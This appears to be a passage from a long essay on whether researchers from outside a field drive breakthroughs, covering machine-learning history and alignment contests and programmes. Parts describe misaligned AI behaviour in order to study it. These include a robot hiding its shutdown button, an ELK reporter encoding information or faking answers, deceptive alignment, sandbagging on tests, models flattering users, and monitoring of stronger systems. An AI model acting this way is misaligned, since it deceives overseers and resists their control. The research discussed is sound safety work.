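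*Moving boundaries* (Bialek, 2024), by a biological physicist who counts Hopfield as a mentor, traces Hopfield's route from magnets to neurons through haemoglobin, the movement of electrons between proteins, and the way cells correct errors when they copy molecules. Hopfield says in *Physics is a point of view* (2025) that his 1974 paper on error correction led him to think about what networks of reactions do, instead of the structure of molecules. He then supervised Terrence Sejnowski's 1978 doctorate on interacting neurons. In 1980 he left Princeton for a chair in chemistry and biology at the California Institute of Technology, where he could experiment freely with computers, according to *They used physics to find patterns in information* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2024).

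Hopfield had no record in neural networks in 1982, but he had spent more than a decade learning to do physics on biological problems. The five-year test leaves out most of that time. The move also hurt his prospects in physics. Laussy, in *Hopfield14a*, quotes Hopfield as recalling that he had strayed too far from conventional physics for any physics department to try to recruit him. A funder hoping for another Hopfield might have to support someone through many years of work that belongs to neither field.

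### What the Nobel Prize can show

According to Bialek, some physicists complained on social media that the prize wasn't for real physics. Ball, a science writer, rejects this objection in Hopfield's case because all of Hopfield's thinking draws on theoretical physics. Hopfield sees physics as a way of understanding the world rather than a list of subjects. When Bialek asked him how he had decided to change fields, Hopfield replied, "I kept doing the same things and the fields moved past me."

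The more important problem for premise 4 is that a physics committee looks for contributions from physics. A psychology committee could have told much the same history through Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that neurons strengthen their connections by firing together, and then Rosenblatt and Rumelhart.

Hinton's half of the prize is a better example of cooperation than of work by outsiders. He had studied experimental psychology and then artificial intelligence, but his collaborator Sejnowski had trained under Hopfield. Together they changed the Hopfield network so that it sometimes moves to a state of higher energy. After running for long enough, their Boltzmann machine visits each state with a probability proportional to e^(−E/T), where E is the state's energy and T acts as a temperature. At T = 1, a state with two more units of energy than another is about 14% as likely. They also added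 hidden nodes, which don't represent the data directly but can capture patterns in it. Finally, they found a way to adjust the connections so that the machine produces data like its training examples.

The Boltzmann machine was too slow for most uses. In the 2000s Hinton used a simplified version to give deep networks a good starting point, but within a few years faster computers had made this step unnecessary. Today's networks learn by backpropagation, which uses the chain rule of calculus to work out how much each connection contributed to an error. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams showed in 1986 that it could train networks with hidden nodes to do things that simpler networks couldn't. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences says they had reinvented the method, which had appeared in a Finnish master's thesis in 1970.

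It is hard to say how much later progress depended on physics. Bialek concedes that ChatGPT might have existed without Hopfield networks or Boltzmann machines, though both were part of the history that led to it. Graham Taylor, a former student of Hinton, tells Physics Today that excitement about the simplified Boltzmann machine brought new students into the field. An idea can matter a great deal this way even if engineers later stop using it.

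Hopfield's work also has a more direct link to current models. In 2016 he and Dmitry Krotov replaced the square in one form of the energy formula with a steeper function. With an nth power, the number of patterns the network can store grows as N^(n−1) instead of N, where N is the number of neurons. Other researchers later connected such networks with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer already existed by then, so physics helped to interpret a design that insiders had produced.

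### Destroying an image slowly

The field of a researcher's degree can be misleading. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein took his doctorate in biophysics, but his thesis was about training probabilistic models. According to ICLR, a machine-learning conference where he has spoken, he did his doctoral research in a centre for theoretical neuroscience at Berkeley and had previously studied Mars. Quanta Magazine (2023) describes him at the time of his work on diffusion models as a researcher on generative models with a side interest in non-equilibrium thermodynamics, the physics of systems that have not settled down.

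A generative model needs some way to represent which images are likely. One approach is to give each image x a positive score φ(x) and divide by the total of all the scores, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

p(x) = φ(x)/Z.

But calculating Z is usually hopeless. Even black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels come in 2¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10³⁰.

Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, avoided this calculation by destroying images gradually and training a network to reverse the process. At each step they shrink every pixel's value slightly and add a little noise:

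x_t = √(1 − β) x_(t−1) + √β ε.

Here ε is random noise and β sets how much is added. If β is 0.02 at every step, about 36% of the original signal remains after 100 steps, and practically none after 1,000. The network learns to undo one step at a time. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and works backwards.

The gradual destruction is the part inspired by physics. When each step is small enough, its reversal has the same mathematical form, so the network only has to learn the centre and spread of a bell curve. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues also use a quasi-static process, a change so slow that the forward and backward paths match. In that limit, a single noisy path gives an image's exact probability.

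Much of this already had a counterpart in machine learning. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues point out that machine learning researchers knew the Jarzynski equality, a physics result from 1997, as annealed importance sampling. Their training objective also resembles the one used in other generative models of the time. They needed to know both literatures to see that a technique from one could solve a problem in the other. This fits the suggestion that outsiders do well when they apply tools they already know to a problem they have learned properly.

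Blopig's *A timeline of sampling methods of diffusion models* dates the modern era of diffusion to 2020, when Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel turned the idea into a simpler method that trained reliably. All three were computer scientists at Berkeley. If we date the breakthrough to 2020 instead of 2015, its entry in the table changes from outside to inside, judged by academic degree.

### Straight lines in the data

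Jared Kaplan is closer to the recruit that advocates of outsiders have in mind. He was a physics professor who had published mainly on quantum theory and gravity before he began working on neural networks. In 2020 he, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured the loss, the average penalty for predicting text badly. When data and training time weren't the limit, the loss L followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

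L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076,

where N_c is a constant. Doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, and multiplying it by ten cuts the loss by about 16%, whether the model started with a million parameters or a billion. On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line. A company can therefore measure a few small models and estimate how well a much larger one will predict text before paying to train it.

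Power laws are common in physics, where very different materials can follow the same law near a change of phase. The team carried over physicists' habit of looking for a few large-scale quantities that matter and ignoring most of the rest. They found that a network's size mattered far more than its exact shape. They compared their results to the gas laws, which relate pressure, volume and temperature without describing individual molecules.

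Insiders had come close to the same discovery. In 2017 researchers at the Chinese company Baidu reported power laws for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech. The OpenAI group included people with long experience of training language models, and Dario Amodei, its senior member, had worked at Baidu. So the physicists perhaps contributed more by taking the regularity seriously and measuring it over a huge range than by finding it.

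Their practical advice was partly wrong. Their results implied that a developer with ten times as much computing power should make the model about 5.5 times as large and train it on 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that both should grow roughly threefold. The DeepMind team caught the mistake because the prediction was precise and they could train models to check it.

### Insiders who borrowed, and outsiders next door

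Temporal-difference learning draws heavily on psychology, though Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who developed it, both had doctorates in computer science. Experiments on conditioning had suggested that animals learn when events differ from what they expect. Suppose a forecaster estimates every day how likely it is to rain on Saturday, and says 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. A temporal-difference learner uses Tuesday's estimate to raise the estimate for days like Monday, without waiting to see whether it rains. Sutton had a first degree in psychology, and he and Barto had published models of conditioning, so the field did not have to recruit a psychologist to get the idea.

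Whether AlexNet came from outsiders depends on which field one means. In 2012 it won a contest in recognising objects in photographs with an error rate of 15.3%, against the runner-up's 26.2%. Most computer-vision researchers were then using features that people had designed by hand. The people who built AlexNet were established neural-network researchers, so they were insiders to machine learning but outsiders to mainstream vision. They did have some experience with images, since Alex Krizhevsky had already trained networks on small photographs. Like most of the newcomers who entered subfields after an eminent scientist died, they came from a neighbouring field.

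Two of the cases support looking to theorists more than to people from distant disciplines. Vladimir Vapnik had worked on the statistical theory of learning since the 1960s. Support vector machines apply that theory by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes of examples. His co-authors Bernhard Boser and Isabelle Guyon had been working on neural networks at Bell Labs.

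Learning from human preferences, the basis of RLHF, is the only turning point in the table that is also an alignment method. In one experiment, people taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by comparing about 900 pairs of short clips. Other researchers had used comparisons before, so the main advance was making the approach work with deep neural networks, which took practical skill as well as theory. Christiano's earlier publications were mostly on the theory of algorithms, but several of his co-authors already worked on machine learning.

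### Why the table can mislead

A list of turning points contains only successes. Physics Today describes a flurry of physicists who, inspired by Hopfield, began studying neural networks in the 1980s. Many worked on how much his model could store, a question that suited the tools they already had. To estimate a physicist's chance of a breakthrough, we would need to know how many entered the field and what they achieved.

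Rosenblatt's own career illustrates the problem, because a list of breakthroughs includes his perceptron but omits his later research on rats. In the late 1960s he began investigating reports that untrained rats could acquire learned behaviour from injections of trained rats' brain extract. After several years, he had shown that any such effect was tiny at most. The work was useful, but it didn't start a new field.

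The early entries also exaggerate the role of outsiders. Rosenblatt finished his doctorate in 1956, six years before the first computer science department in the United States opened, and almost everyone working on learning machines then had a degree in another field. If outsiders made all the breakthroughs but were also the only people trying, their share of the breakthroughs equals their share of the researchers, so they had no advantage. Alignment is in a similar position today, since hardly anyone has a degree in it.

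The choice of cases also affects the result. Convolutional networks, long short-term memory (an early network for handling sequences) and generative adversarial networks would all have been reasonable additions, and computer scientists led the work on each. Adding them would raise the share of turning points credited to insiders on both tests from three of ten to six of 13.

Most of the ideas in the table were also easy to test. A Hopfield network either recovers its patterns or doesn't, and anyone can see whether a diffusion model produces convincing images. Newcomers could therefore show that an idea worked without having a reputation. A physicist with a new theory of honest reporting would have no comparable way to show that it worked on the vault problem.

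## Open prizes for conceptual ideas

Three prize contests between 2017 and 2023 paid about $400,000 in total for ideas about alignment. In each contest, outsiders and insiders worked on the same problem under the same rules, so the contests test premise 4 more directly than the history of machine learning can. But they don't show how likely an outsider was to win, because the organisers published little about the people who lost.

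### The ELK prize

In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered money for ways to train an honest reporter for the vault. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry would win at least $5,000 without solving the problem if it survived every counterexample published so far and ARC needed a new one to break it. A promising idea that ARC had never considered could win $50,000. Entrants had about six weeks. ARC invited "dumb" questions, and a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* encouraged newcomers to enter because the field was so young that they needed few prerequisites.

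The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Nobody won $50,000. Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. ARC had underestimated how similar the proposals would be. Of the 29 prizewinning entries ARC lists by name, 16 used versions of the first idea in this table.

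| Proposal | Why it might favour an honest reporter | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that help a second AI, for example to guess the predictor's internal state | The truth should be more useful than a person's beliefs | The reporter passes on information in code, through its answers to questions people can't settle |
| Penalise sudden changes in the answers | A person's beliefs can flip when the world has barely changed | The predictor's internal state may change slightly when the world changes a lot |
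| Limit how much of the predictor's state the reporter reads | Imitating a person takes the whole footage | A few facts sometimes settle what a person will believe before they settle what is true |
| Compress the predictor's state first | Compression could remove what the reporter needs to imitate a person | The best compression may itself be a summary of what a person would believe |
| Alter the predictor's state until one answer changes, then see if the other answers still make sense | A false answer shouldn't have sensible consequences | The reporter detects the alteration and invents answers to match |
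| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | An honest reporter should need only small updates | The predictor starts to use a new way of predicting, and imitating a person is the easier thing to add |

ARC notes that the last proposal resembles a common view among optimistic machine-learning researchers, that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest. ARC may also be partly responsible for the similarity among entries, because entrants had all read its long report and six weeks is too short for most people to apply a body of theory new to alignment.

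The penalty on sudden changes came from Sam Marks, then a doctoral student in mathematics. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, and the screen plays a film of the diamond still in place. The camera takes 300 pictures a second, or one every 3.3 milliseconds. On the first attempt the screen takes a second to go up, and on each later attempt it takes half as long. The ninth attempt takes 3.9 milliseconds, so at least one picture shows the screen partway up. The tenth takes 2 milliseconds and can fit between two pictures.

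These two attempts are almost identical, and the thief gets the diamond in both. A direct translator might put the chance that the diamond is still there at 0.01 each time. A human simulator would go from 0.01 to 0.99, because a person watching the tenth attempt would see nothing wrong. Training could therefore search for pairs of situations in which the predictor's activations are nearly the same, and penalise the reporter for the difference between its two answers. Here the penalty is 0 for the translator and 0.98 for the simulator. The simulator's answer can jump because it works backwards from pictures to the world, and the inverse of a continuous function can be discontinuous.

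ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as something like sentences. "The diamond is in the vault" and "the diamond is not in the vault" differ by one word, so their activations may be close even though their meanings are opposite. The translator would then be the one whose answers jump. Requiring the predictor to represent the world more smoothly doesn't obviously help, since a tiny change in a ball's momentum can put the ball somewhere quite different a few seconds later. ARC hadn't found a definition of continuity that avoids these problems.

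The Alignment Research Center (ARC) did not publish the winners' affiliations, but many are well known. Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar and Mary Phuong worked at DeepMind, Jacob Hilton at OpenAI and Abram Demski at MIRI. Besides Marks, the outsiders by training included Adam Jermyn, an astrophysicist, and Derek Shiller, a philosopher. Holden Karnofsky, who has a degree in social studies and helped to run the foundation Open Philanthropy, came closest to being a generalist. According to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, he would have won $15,000 if he hadn't been on ARC's board. He spent perhaps 20 to 30 hours on his entry and didn't think he had made substantive progress on alignment. He had also been thinking about AI risk and funding work on it for years.

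None of the six proposals became the main approach of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Later in 2022, ARC described its work on ELK as centred on the "presumption of independence", which roughly means treating quantities as unrelated until one finds a reason to think otherwise. Marks and Jermyn went on to do safety research at Anthropic, and Hilton moved to ARC. AIcrowd, a company that hosts contests, lists him as an organiser of ARC's 2026 contest. All three might have made these moves without a prize, but contests may be better for finding researchers than for finding solutions.

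### The AI Alignment Prize

An earlier contest had mostly rewarded people already in the field. Christiano funded the AI Alignment Prize, which accepted almost any new idea about alignment that its author had posted publicly.

| Round | Entries | Awards | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| November to December 2017 | over 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| January to April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| April to June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 |
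| July to December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |

Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy won or shared six of the 17 awards. *Announcement* (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018) lists both as MIRI researchers. In the second round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave first prize to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI. Even the winners without an affiliation were often not new to the field. Alex Mennen, for example, traced one of his winning ideas to a 2017 summer programme for AI researchers.

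The clearest example of a newcomer was Alexander Turner, a computer science student researching molecule design. In the third round Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave him second prize for "whitelisting", in which an agent has a list of the changes it may make to its surroundings and is penalised for any other. He had the core idea within an hour of starting to think about the problem, then worked on it for five to ten hours a week. In the fourth round he won a first prize for a replacement, attainable utility preservation, which penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. A robot that smashes a vase can no longer do anything that requires the vase, so it is penalised even if nobody told it to protect vases. Turner developed this into a line of research with several papers. He was new to alignment, but his discipline was close to machine learning.

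Kosoy's third-round entry, a research agenda based on the mathematics of learning, was also followed up. *Prize and fast track to alignment research at ALTER* describes a later contest whose organiser mainly wanted to hire people to advance the agenda. Kosoy was already working on the agenda, but she thought she would have written her entry much later or not at all without the prize. Garrabrant similarly said his winning first-round essay had sat in his drafts for months, about a fifth finished.

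*2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* attributes the contest's trouble to its lack of prestige and the large amount of time it took from the organisers. Slepnev also thought nobody would do good safety work for a chance at $5,000. Some readers stopped considering an entry because the winners were professionals whose work they couldn't match. Others objected to rewarding a 67-page paper that was under way before the contest. Christiano replied that he wanted people who did good alignment work to have plenty of money, whether or not a prize had caused the work. That is a reasonable aim for a funder, but it makes the contest a poor test of outsiders. A MIRI researcher could submit existing work, but a physicist with a salary and no alignment papers had little reason to spend months on an entry.

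### A philosopher and the shutdown button

The AI Alignment Awards of 2022 and 2023 had the best result for outsiders. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* said entrants needed no experience of AI safety, and offered up to $100,000 for exceptional work on either of two problems. The first was goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The second was the shutdown problem, which is to design a useful agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button and doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing. According to *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, seven of the 118 entries won prizes of $5,000 to $16,000.

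The largest prize went to Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford, for an entry on the shutdown problem. Suppose a robot values only the parts it makes. There is a 50% chance that someone will press its shutdown button early, after it has made 5 parts, and a 50% chance that they will press it late, after it has made 10. Hiding the button would mean making one fewer part in either case, but would cut the chance of an early press to 10%. The robot hides the button because it then expects to make 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.5 parts, compared with 7.5 if it leaves the button alone.

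Thornley proved that problems of this kind affect a wide class of agents, then looked for an assumption of the proof that a designer could drop. He chose completeness, which rules out what he calls preferential gaps. Someone who can't choose between a career in law and one in music will probably still be unable to choose if the law firm adds £100 to the salary. If she were exactly indifferent, the £100 would settle it. Thornley wants agents to have such gaps between any two futures in which the button is pressed at different times, but ordinary preferences between futures in which it is pressed at the same time. His robot therefore has no preference for a late press. It also follows a rule that, roughly, rejects an action that does worse no matter when the button is pressed. Hiding the button gives it 4 parts instead of 5, or 9 instead of 10, so it leaves the button alone.

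Thornley would train such an agent by putting it in the same situation many times and rewarding it for choosing shorter and longer futures about equally often. He acknowledges that this is speculative and that an agent might lose the gaps in its preferences as it becomes more capable.

Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for a proof that no agent can always follow two sensible rules, so any solution must sometimes break one. The first rule is that if two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent chooses the one that produces more on average. The second is that if one action produces more than another both with a shutdown and without one, the agent chooses it.

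| Action | Chance of shutdown | Output if shut down | Output if not | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9.0 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 12 | 2.1 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 11 | 9.9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2.0 |

The first rule puts A above B and C above D. The second puts B above C and D above A, so the preferences are circular. Thornley's agent seems to avoid this cycle because it need not prefer A to B, but that means it might choose B and produce less than a quarter as much on average.

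Philosophers had argued about incomplete preferences for decades before anyone applied them to a shutdown button. Thornley's success looks much like the crystallographer's on InnoCentive, since he applied a common tool from his own field to a problem somebody else had already stated clearly. He and his colleagues have since developed the idea into a line of research, training simple agents in small grid worlds to choose between shorter and longer futures in this way.

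The other winners had varied backgrounds. Paul de Font-Reaulx, a graduate student in philosophy, won $5,000 for a proposal about the structure of human values. Thane Ruthenis, an independent alignment researcher, had already won an ELK prize. A team from Anthropic won $6,000 for using language models to write tests of other models' behaviour. The tests showed that larger models more often repeat users' opinions back to them. Other researchers have used these tests widely, so the entry with the most practical influence probably came from machine learning.

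Soares and Wentworth were among the judges, and both already believed that alignment needs new concepts. Some machine-learning researchers complained that the panel included hardly anyone senior from their field, and a specialist in corrigibility wondered how less radical proposals would fare. Even so, Wentworth wrote that Ruthenis's proposal "isn't particularly promising", though he praised Ruthenis's grasp of the problem. A prize from this panel is good evidence that an idea interested alignment theorists, but weaker evidence that it will help align AI systems.

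In 2023, Open Philanthropy ran a contest for arguments about AI risk and timelines, not for solutions. One first prize of $50,000 went to an essay that used financial markets to argue about when advanced AI will arrive. The other went to Quintin Pope, a doctoral student in computer science, for arguing that evolution provides no evidence for Soares's sharp left turn. So the contest rewarded both knowledge from outside machine learning and criticism from a technical insider.

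### Contests with a score

In *AI safety prizes*, OscarD (2026) argues that prizes work best when nobody can predict the winner but anyone can verify the solution. He doubts that anybody can describe a solution to alignment, or even to a narrow part of it, precisely enough to make it verifiable. Two contests in 2026 avoided this difficulty by choosing problems with measurable answers. One was Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), in which teams built lie detectors for language models that the organisers had induced to lie.

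The other is closer to theory. In the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, entrants receive the weights of a random neural network and must estimate its average output over random inputs. The obvious method, averaging the outputs from many sampled inputs, is a poor way to find behaviour that a system shows only rarely. ARC hopes to calculate the answer from the weights instead. For a single neuron that receives a standard normal input and outputs it if positive and 0 otherwise, the exact average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. An estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06. In a deep network, the calculation gets harder with each layer and its errors build up.

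In the first phase, the leading methods were variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organisers made the networks wider and shallower for the second phase, which closed in October, to give the kind of method ARC wanted a better chance. The first-phase score had worked as a test of accuracy, but it hadn't led entrants to the concepts ARC was looking for.

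It also gave people a reason not to share their ideas. *A technique census of Phase 1* cites one participant who looked through 1,405 graded entries and found that 864 had scored better than his own, nearly all without a published explanation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also encouraged entrants to use language models, so a newcomer's high score may partly reflect knowledge supplied by the model. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* set aside separate prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 for the ideas themselves. ARC awards these at its discretion to the method it thinks most improves understanding.

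## Programmes built to recruit outsiders

A contest pays only the winners, so an outsider who spends months on a losing entry earns nothing. Several organisations have instead tried supporting outsiders before they produce anything.

### MIRI's mathematicians

MIRI was the first to recruit outsiders to alignment on any scale. In 2013 it turned from running public conferences to mathematical research, and began inviting mathematicians and computer scientists to week-long workshops. Its researchers thought the field lacked theory, because nobody could describe a safe and useful agent even assuming unlimited computing power. Soares and Fallenstein compared this to chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a procedure that would play perfectly on a large enough computer, and engineers took almost 50 more years to build a machine that beat the world champion. A mathematician could help with theoretical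 work like Shannon's without having trained a neural network.

One of the early workshops, in April 2013, led to a result about programs that play the prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's code. Suppose each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate. Löb's theorem, a theorem in logic from the 1950s, implies that both programs find the proof and cooperate, even though the setup looks circular. If one of them meets a program that always defects, it finds no proof and defects too. Patrick LaVictoire, a mathematician who co-wrote the paper on this result, later joined MIRI's staff.

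Scott Garrabrant, who won several of the early alignment prizes, joined in a similar way. While finishing a mathematics doctorate in Los Angeles, he belonged to a local discussion group that MIRI supported. In 2016 he and four colleagues published logical induction, MIRI's best-known result. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no computer does. Garrabrant and his colleagues wanted sensible probabilities for mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted.

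They treated the probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. The prices count as reasonable if no trader with a quickly computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. In a long list of statements that some distant digit of π is a 7, for example, about one in ten should be true. If the market kept pricing the shares at 5 cents, a trader could keep buying them and make an average of 5 cents on each. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents, even though nobody has calculated the digits. The paper derives many other properties from the same requirement, but its algorithm is far too slow to use.

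Opinions of MIRI's work varied a lot. In 2016 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked experts to review MIRI's recent papers. The foundation compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. A year later it gave MIRI $3.75 million, partly because a leading machine-learning researcher had reviewed MIRI's work on logical induction very favourably.

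MIRI's problems and vocabulary have arguably spread further than its theorems. Thornley's prizewinning entry was about the shutdown problem, which MIRI researchers had set out years earlier. The term "deceptive alignment", for a system that behaves well in training to protect a different goal, comes from a 2019 paper that Evan Hubinger began as an intern at MIRI. AI companies now look for this behaviour in their models. The concept is probably the best evidence from any of these programmes that recruitment can produce new ideas that people use. But Hubinger had studied mathematics and computer science, so his case is stronger evidence for recruiting newcomers and theorists than for recruiting people from distant fields.

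MIRI eventually gave up on its own research. In 2017 it started another programme, which relied more on engineers and kept most of its results private, but in 2020 it reported that the programme had largely failed. In 2024 it turned to policy and public communication, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and parted with its agent-foundations team. That decision reflects the speed of AI progress as well as what the mathematicians had achieved.

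### Refine and different "shapes of mind"

Adam Shimi, then at the London company Conjecture, thought that newcomers to alignment were learning too much from the people already in it. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) gives his reasoning. Beginners with an established mentor pick up that mentor's idea of the problem and then find it hard to try anything very different, while those without one get almost no feedback. Shimi also thought people were wrongly put off by believing they needed advanced mathematics, a machine-learning background or knowledge of the whole literature.

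He wanted people with varied "shapes of mind". He thought the evidence about a hard problem is scattered, and each way of looking at the problem reveals only some of it. In his view, a person's natural way of looking at a problem depends on their education, what they know deeply and their life before research. For example, he thought Wentworth approached alignment like a statistical physicist and Christiano like a theoretical computer scientist. He wanted people unlike anyone already in the field, whereas he thought MATS mainly looked for people who resembled its mentors.

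Shimi's programme, Refine, ran from August to October 2022. It gave five people a stipend, travel and housing. They spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on what makes alignment hard, then ten weeks proposing ideas, getting criticism and writing up the results. Shimi was the only regular mentor, and he deliberately had no agenda of his own for them to join.

Few of the five were outsiders to alignment. According to Conjecture, two had already worked closely with the field, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was relatively new. Shimi had advertised mainly on the websites and chat groups of effective altruists and rationalists (a related online community interested in reasoning and AI risk). He later admitted that he was never going to recruit a linguist or a sociologist that way.

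In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), Shimi scored the programme 0 out of 5 on its aim of creating researchers with radically different agendas of their own. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were fairly close to existing approaches. One was still working out an agenda, another had found useful work building up the field, and the last wanted to learn more first. Together they had published about 25 posts, and all five said they would highly recommend the programme.

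Shimi did not plan a second cohort because running one properly would have taken more effort, MATS seemed willing to adopt some of his ideas, and he thought his own research was more neglected. He had also come to doubt the programme's aim, because training people to invent new agendas leaves it to them to work out what would solve alignment, and he wanted to work on that question directly.

The score is very weak evidence about outsiders, even apart from who was selected. If each participant had a 5% chance of producing a radically new agenda, all five would fail 77% of the time. With a 20% chance each, all five would still fail 33% of the time. Shimi also counted within weeks of the programme's end. In 2023 one participant, Tamsin Leake, founded a small organisation, Orthogonal, to pursue an unusual mathematical approach to specifying goals, which might raise the score to one. Another,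 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, later helped organise ILIAD.

### PIBBSS and ILIAD

Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems), has run summer fellowships since 2022. Researchers from other disciplines spend about three months on a project with a mentor from the alignment field. The founders noticed that nobody can study a superintelligent system yet, but researchers have long studied brains, ant colonies, markets and legal systems. Some of what they have learned about how such systems pursue goals or regulate their members' behaviour might apply to AI.

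PIBBSS is more cautious than Refine, because someone in alignment has to see a use for a fellow's expertise. Conjecture therefore describes it as a way to diversify the field rather than a direct attempt to create new approaches. Shimi thought PIBBSS fellows were more varied than his own participants, but that the programme still had trouble recruiting from the fields furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences.

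PIBBSS also began to support some researchers for longer than a summer, including Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, and Paul Riechers, a physicist. They used a mathematical theory of prediction to forecast a geometric pattern in a small transformer's activations, then found it there. They later founded a research organisation, Simplex, which Resolution mentions among the theory groups now expanding. They are close to the kind of recruits expected under premise 4, although they had started the work with another grant. A former fellow from a more distant field, the law professor Gabriel Weil, has worked on how liability law could make AI developers pay for the risks they create. His work may be valuable even if it adds nothing to alignment theory.

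ILIAD mostly gathers people who don't need persuading to work on alignment theory. The first conference brought more than a hundred researchers to Berkeley in 2024 to discuss agent foundations, singular learning theory and other mathematical approaches, and the organisers held another in 2025. Participants proposed much of the programme themselves. The organisers also started a volume of proceedings, to give alignment theory something closer to academic peer review, and the first issue had nine papers. A conference like this can keep mathematicians in the field by giving them colleagues, which the researchers who burned out working alone on the hard problem didn't have. Its effect on participants' ideas is almost impossible to measure, since most of them would have been working on theory anyway.

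### The Alignment Project

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched a much larger programme, the Alignment Project, in July 2025. The main reason, according to Irving's keynote, was that researchers had tried so few approaches that a new one had a good chance of working. UK AISI deliberately chose research areas that it thought the AI safety community underrated. Its call, *The Alignment Project*, invited researchers who "may have never considered this topic before". They could work on designing AI systems that don't attempt dangerous actions, or on stopping systems that do.

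UK AISI received more than 800 applications for its alignment research grants, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. According to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, and announced grants to 60 in February 2026. The grants totalled £27 million, or about £450,000 per project, though the organisers have since rounded the total up to £30 million. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* lists complexity theory, economics, game theory, cognitive science, information theory and cryptography among the subjects. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the money, but says it had no influence on the selection. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that four Canadian projects in the programme draw on fields such as game theory, statistics and physics.

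Grantees can also get computing power and regular conversations with an alignment researcher from the institute. Those conversations may matter as much as the money, because they can give newcomers unwritten knowledge they lack.

The programme funded machine-learning insiders as well as outsiders. One grant went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known machine-learning researchers. Another went to Eva Silverstein, a theoretical physicist at Stanford, and her colleague Surya Ganguli, whose physics background had already contributed to diffusion models. Most training algorithms behave like a ball that rolls downhill with friction and stops somewhere hard to predict. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca designed one that conserves energy, so the ball keeps moving, and the time it spends in each region follows a known probability distribution. Silverstein and Ganguli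 hope to use this to steer training towards aligned solutions.

That idea predates the grant. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (January 2026) found that energy-conserving methods did badly on transformers, and proposed a change to the network that makes them work. The work funded by the grant is supposed to find out whether such an algorithm helps with alignment.

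### What the economists did with it

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) is an early example of what outsiders can do with such a grant. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that works out rules, such as those of an auction, that lead to a good result even when people have private information and their own aims. The paper applies it to AI systems whose goals and abilities are both unknown.

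They start from the observation that a capable model can fail a test on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging, but a weak model can't fake a pass. Suppose a company tests a model before deciding how much money it may spend without approval. If more capable models are also better aligned, the company can let a model that passes spend £1,000 and one that fails spend £100. The capable model has no reason to fail, and the weak one can't pass, so each gets the limit the company would have chosen if it had known everything.

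Now suppose that more capable models are worse aligned. The company would want to give the lower limit to models that pass, but a capable model would then fail deliberately to get the £1,000 limit. In the simple setting that Bergemann and colleagues analyse, the company can do no better than set the same limit for every model, so the test is useless for choosing permissions. Developers can learn something specific from this about when to rely on evaluations, without a theory of what happens inside the network.

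Some of their other results depend on the fact that a firm pays its staff real money, while the reward in training is only a number, which the developer can make as large as it likes. Bergemann and colleagues use this to design rewards under which a weak AI monitor, even one with unknown aims of its own, always does best by getting a stronger system to do what people want. But the monitor must be able to see how the stronger system is misaligned, for example by reading its reasoning. That assumption avoids much of what makes ELK hard, and recent models increasingly do not write out their reasoning.

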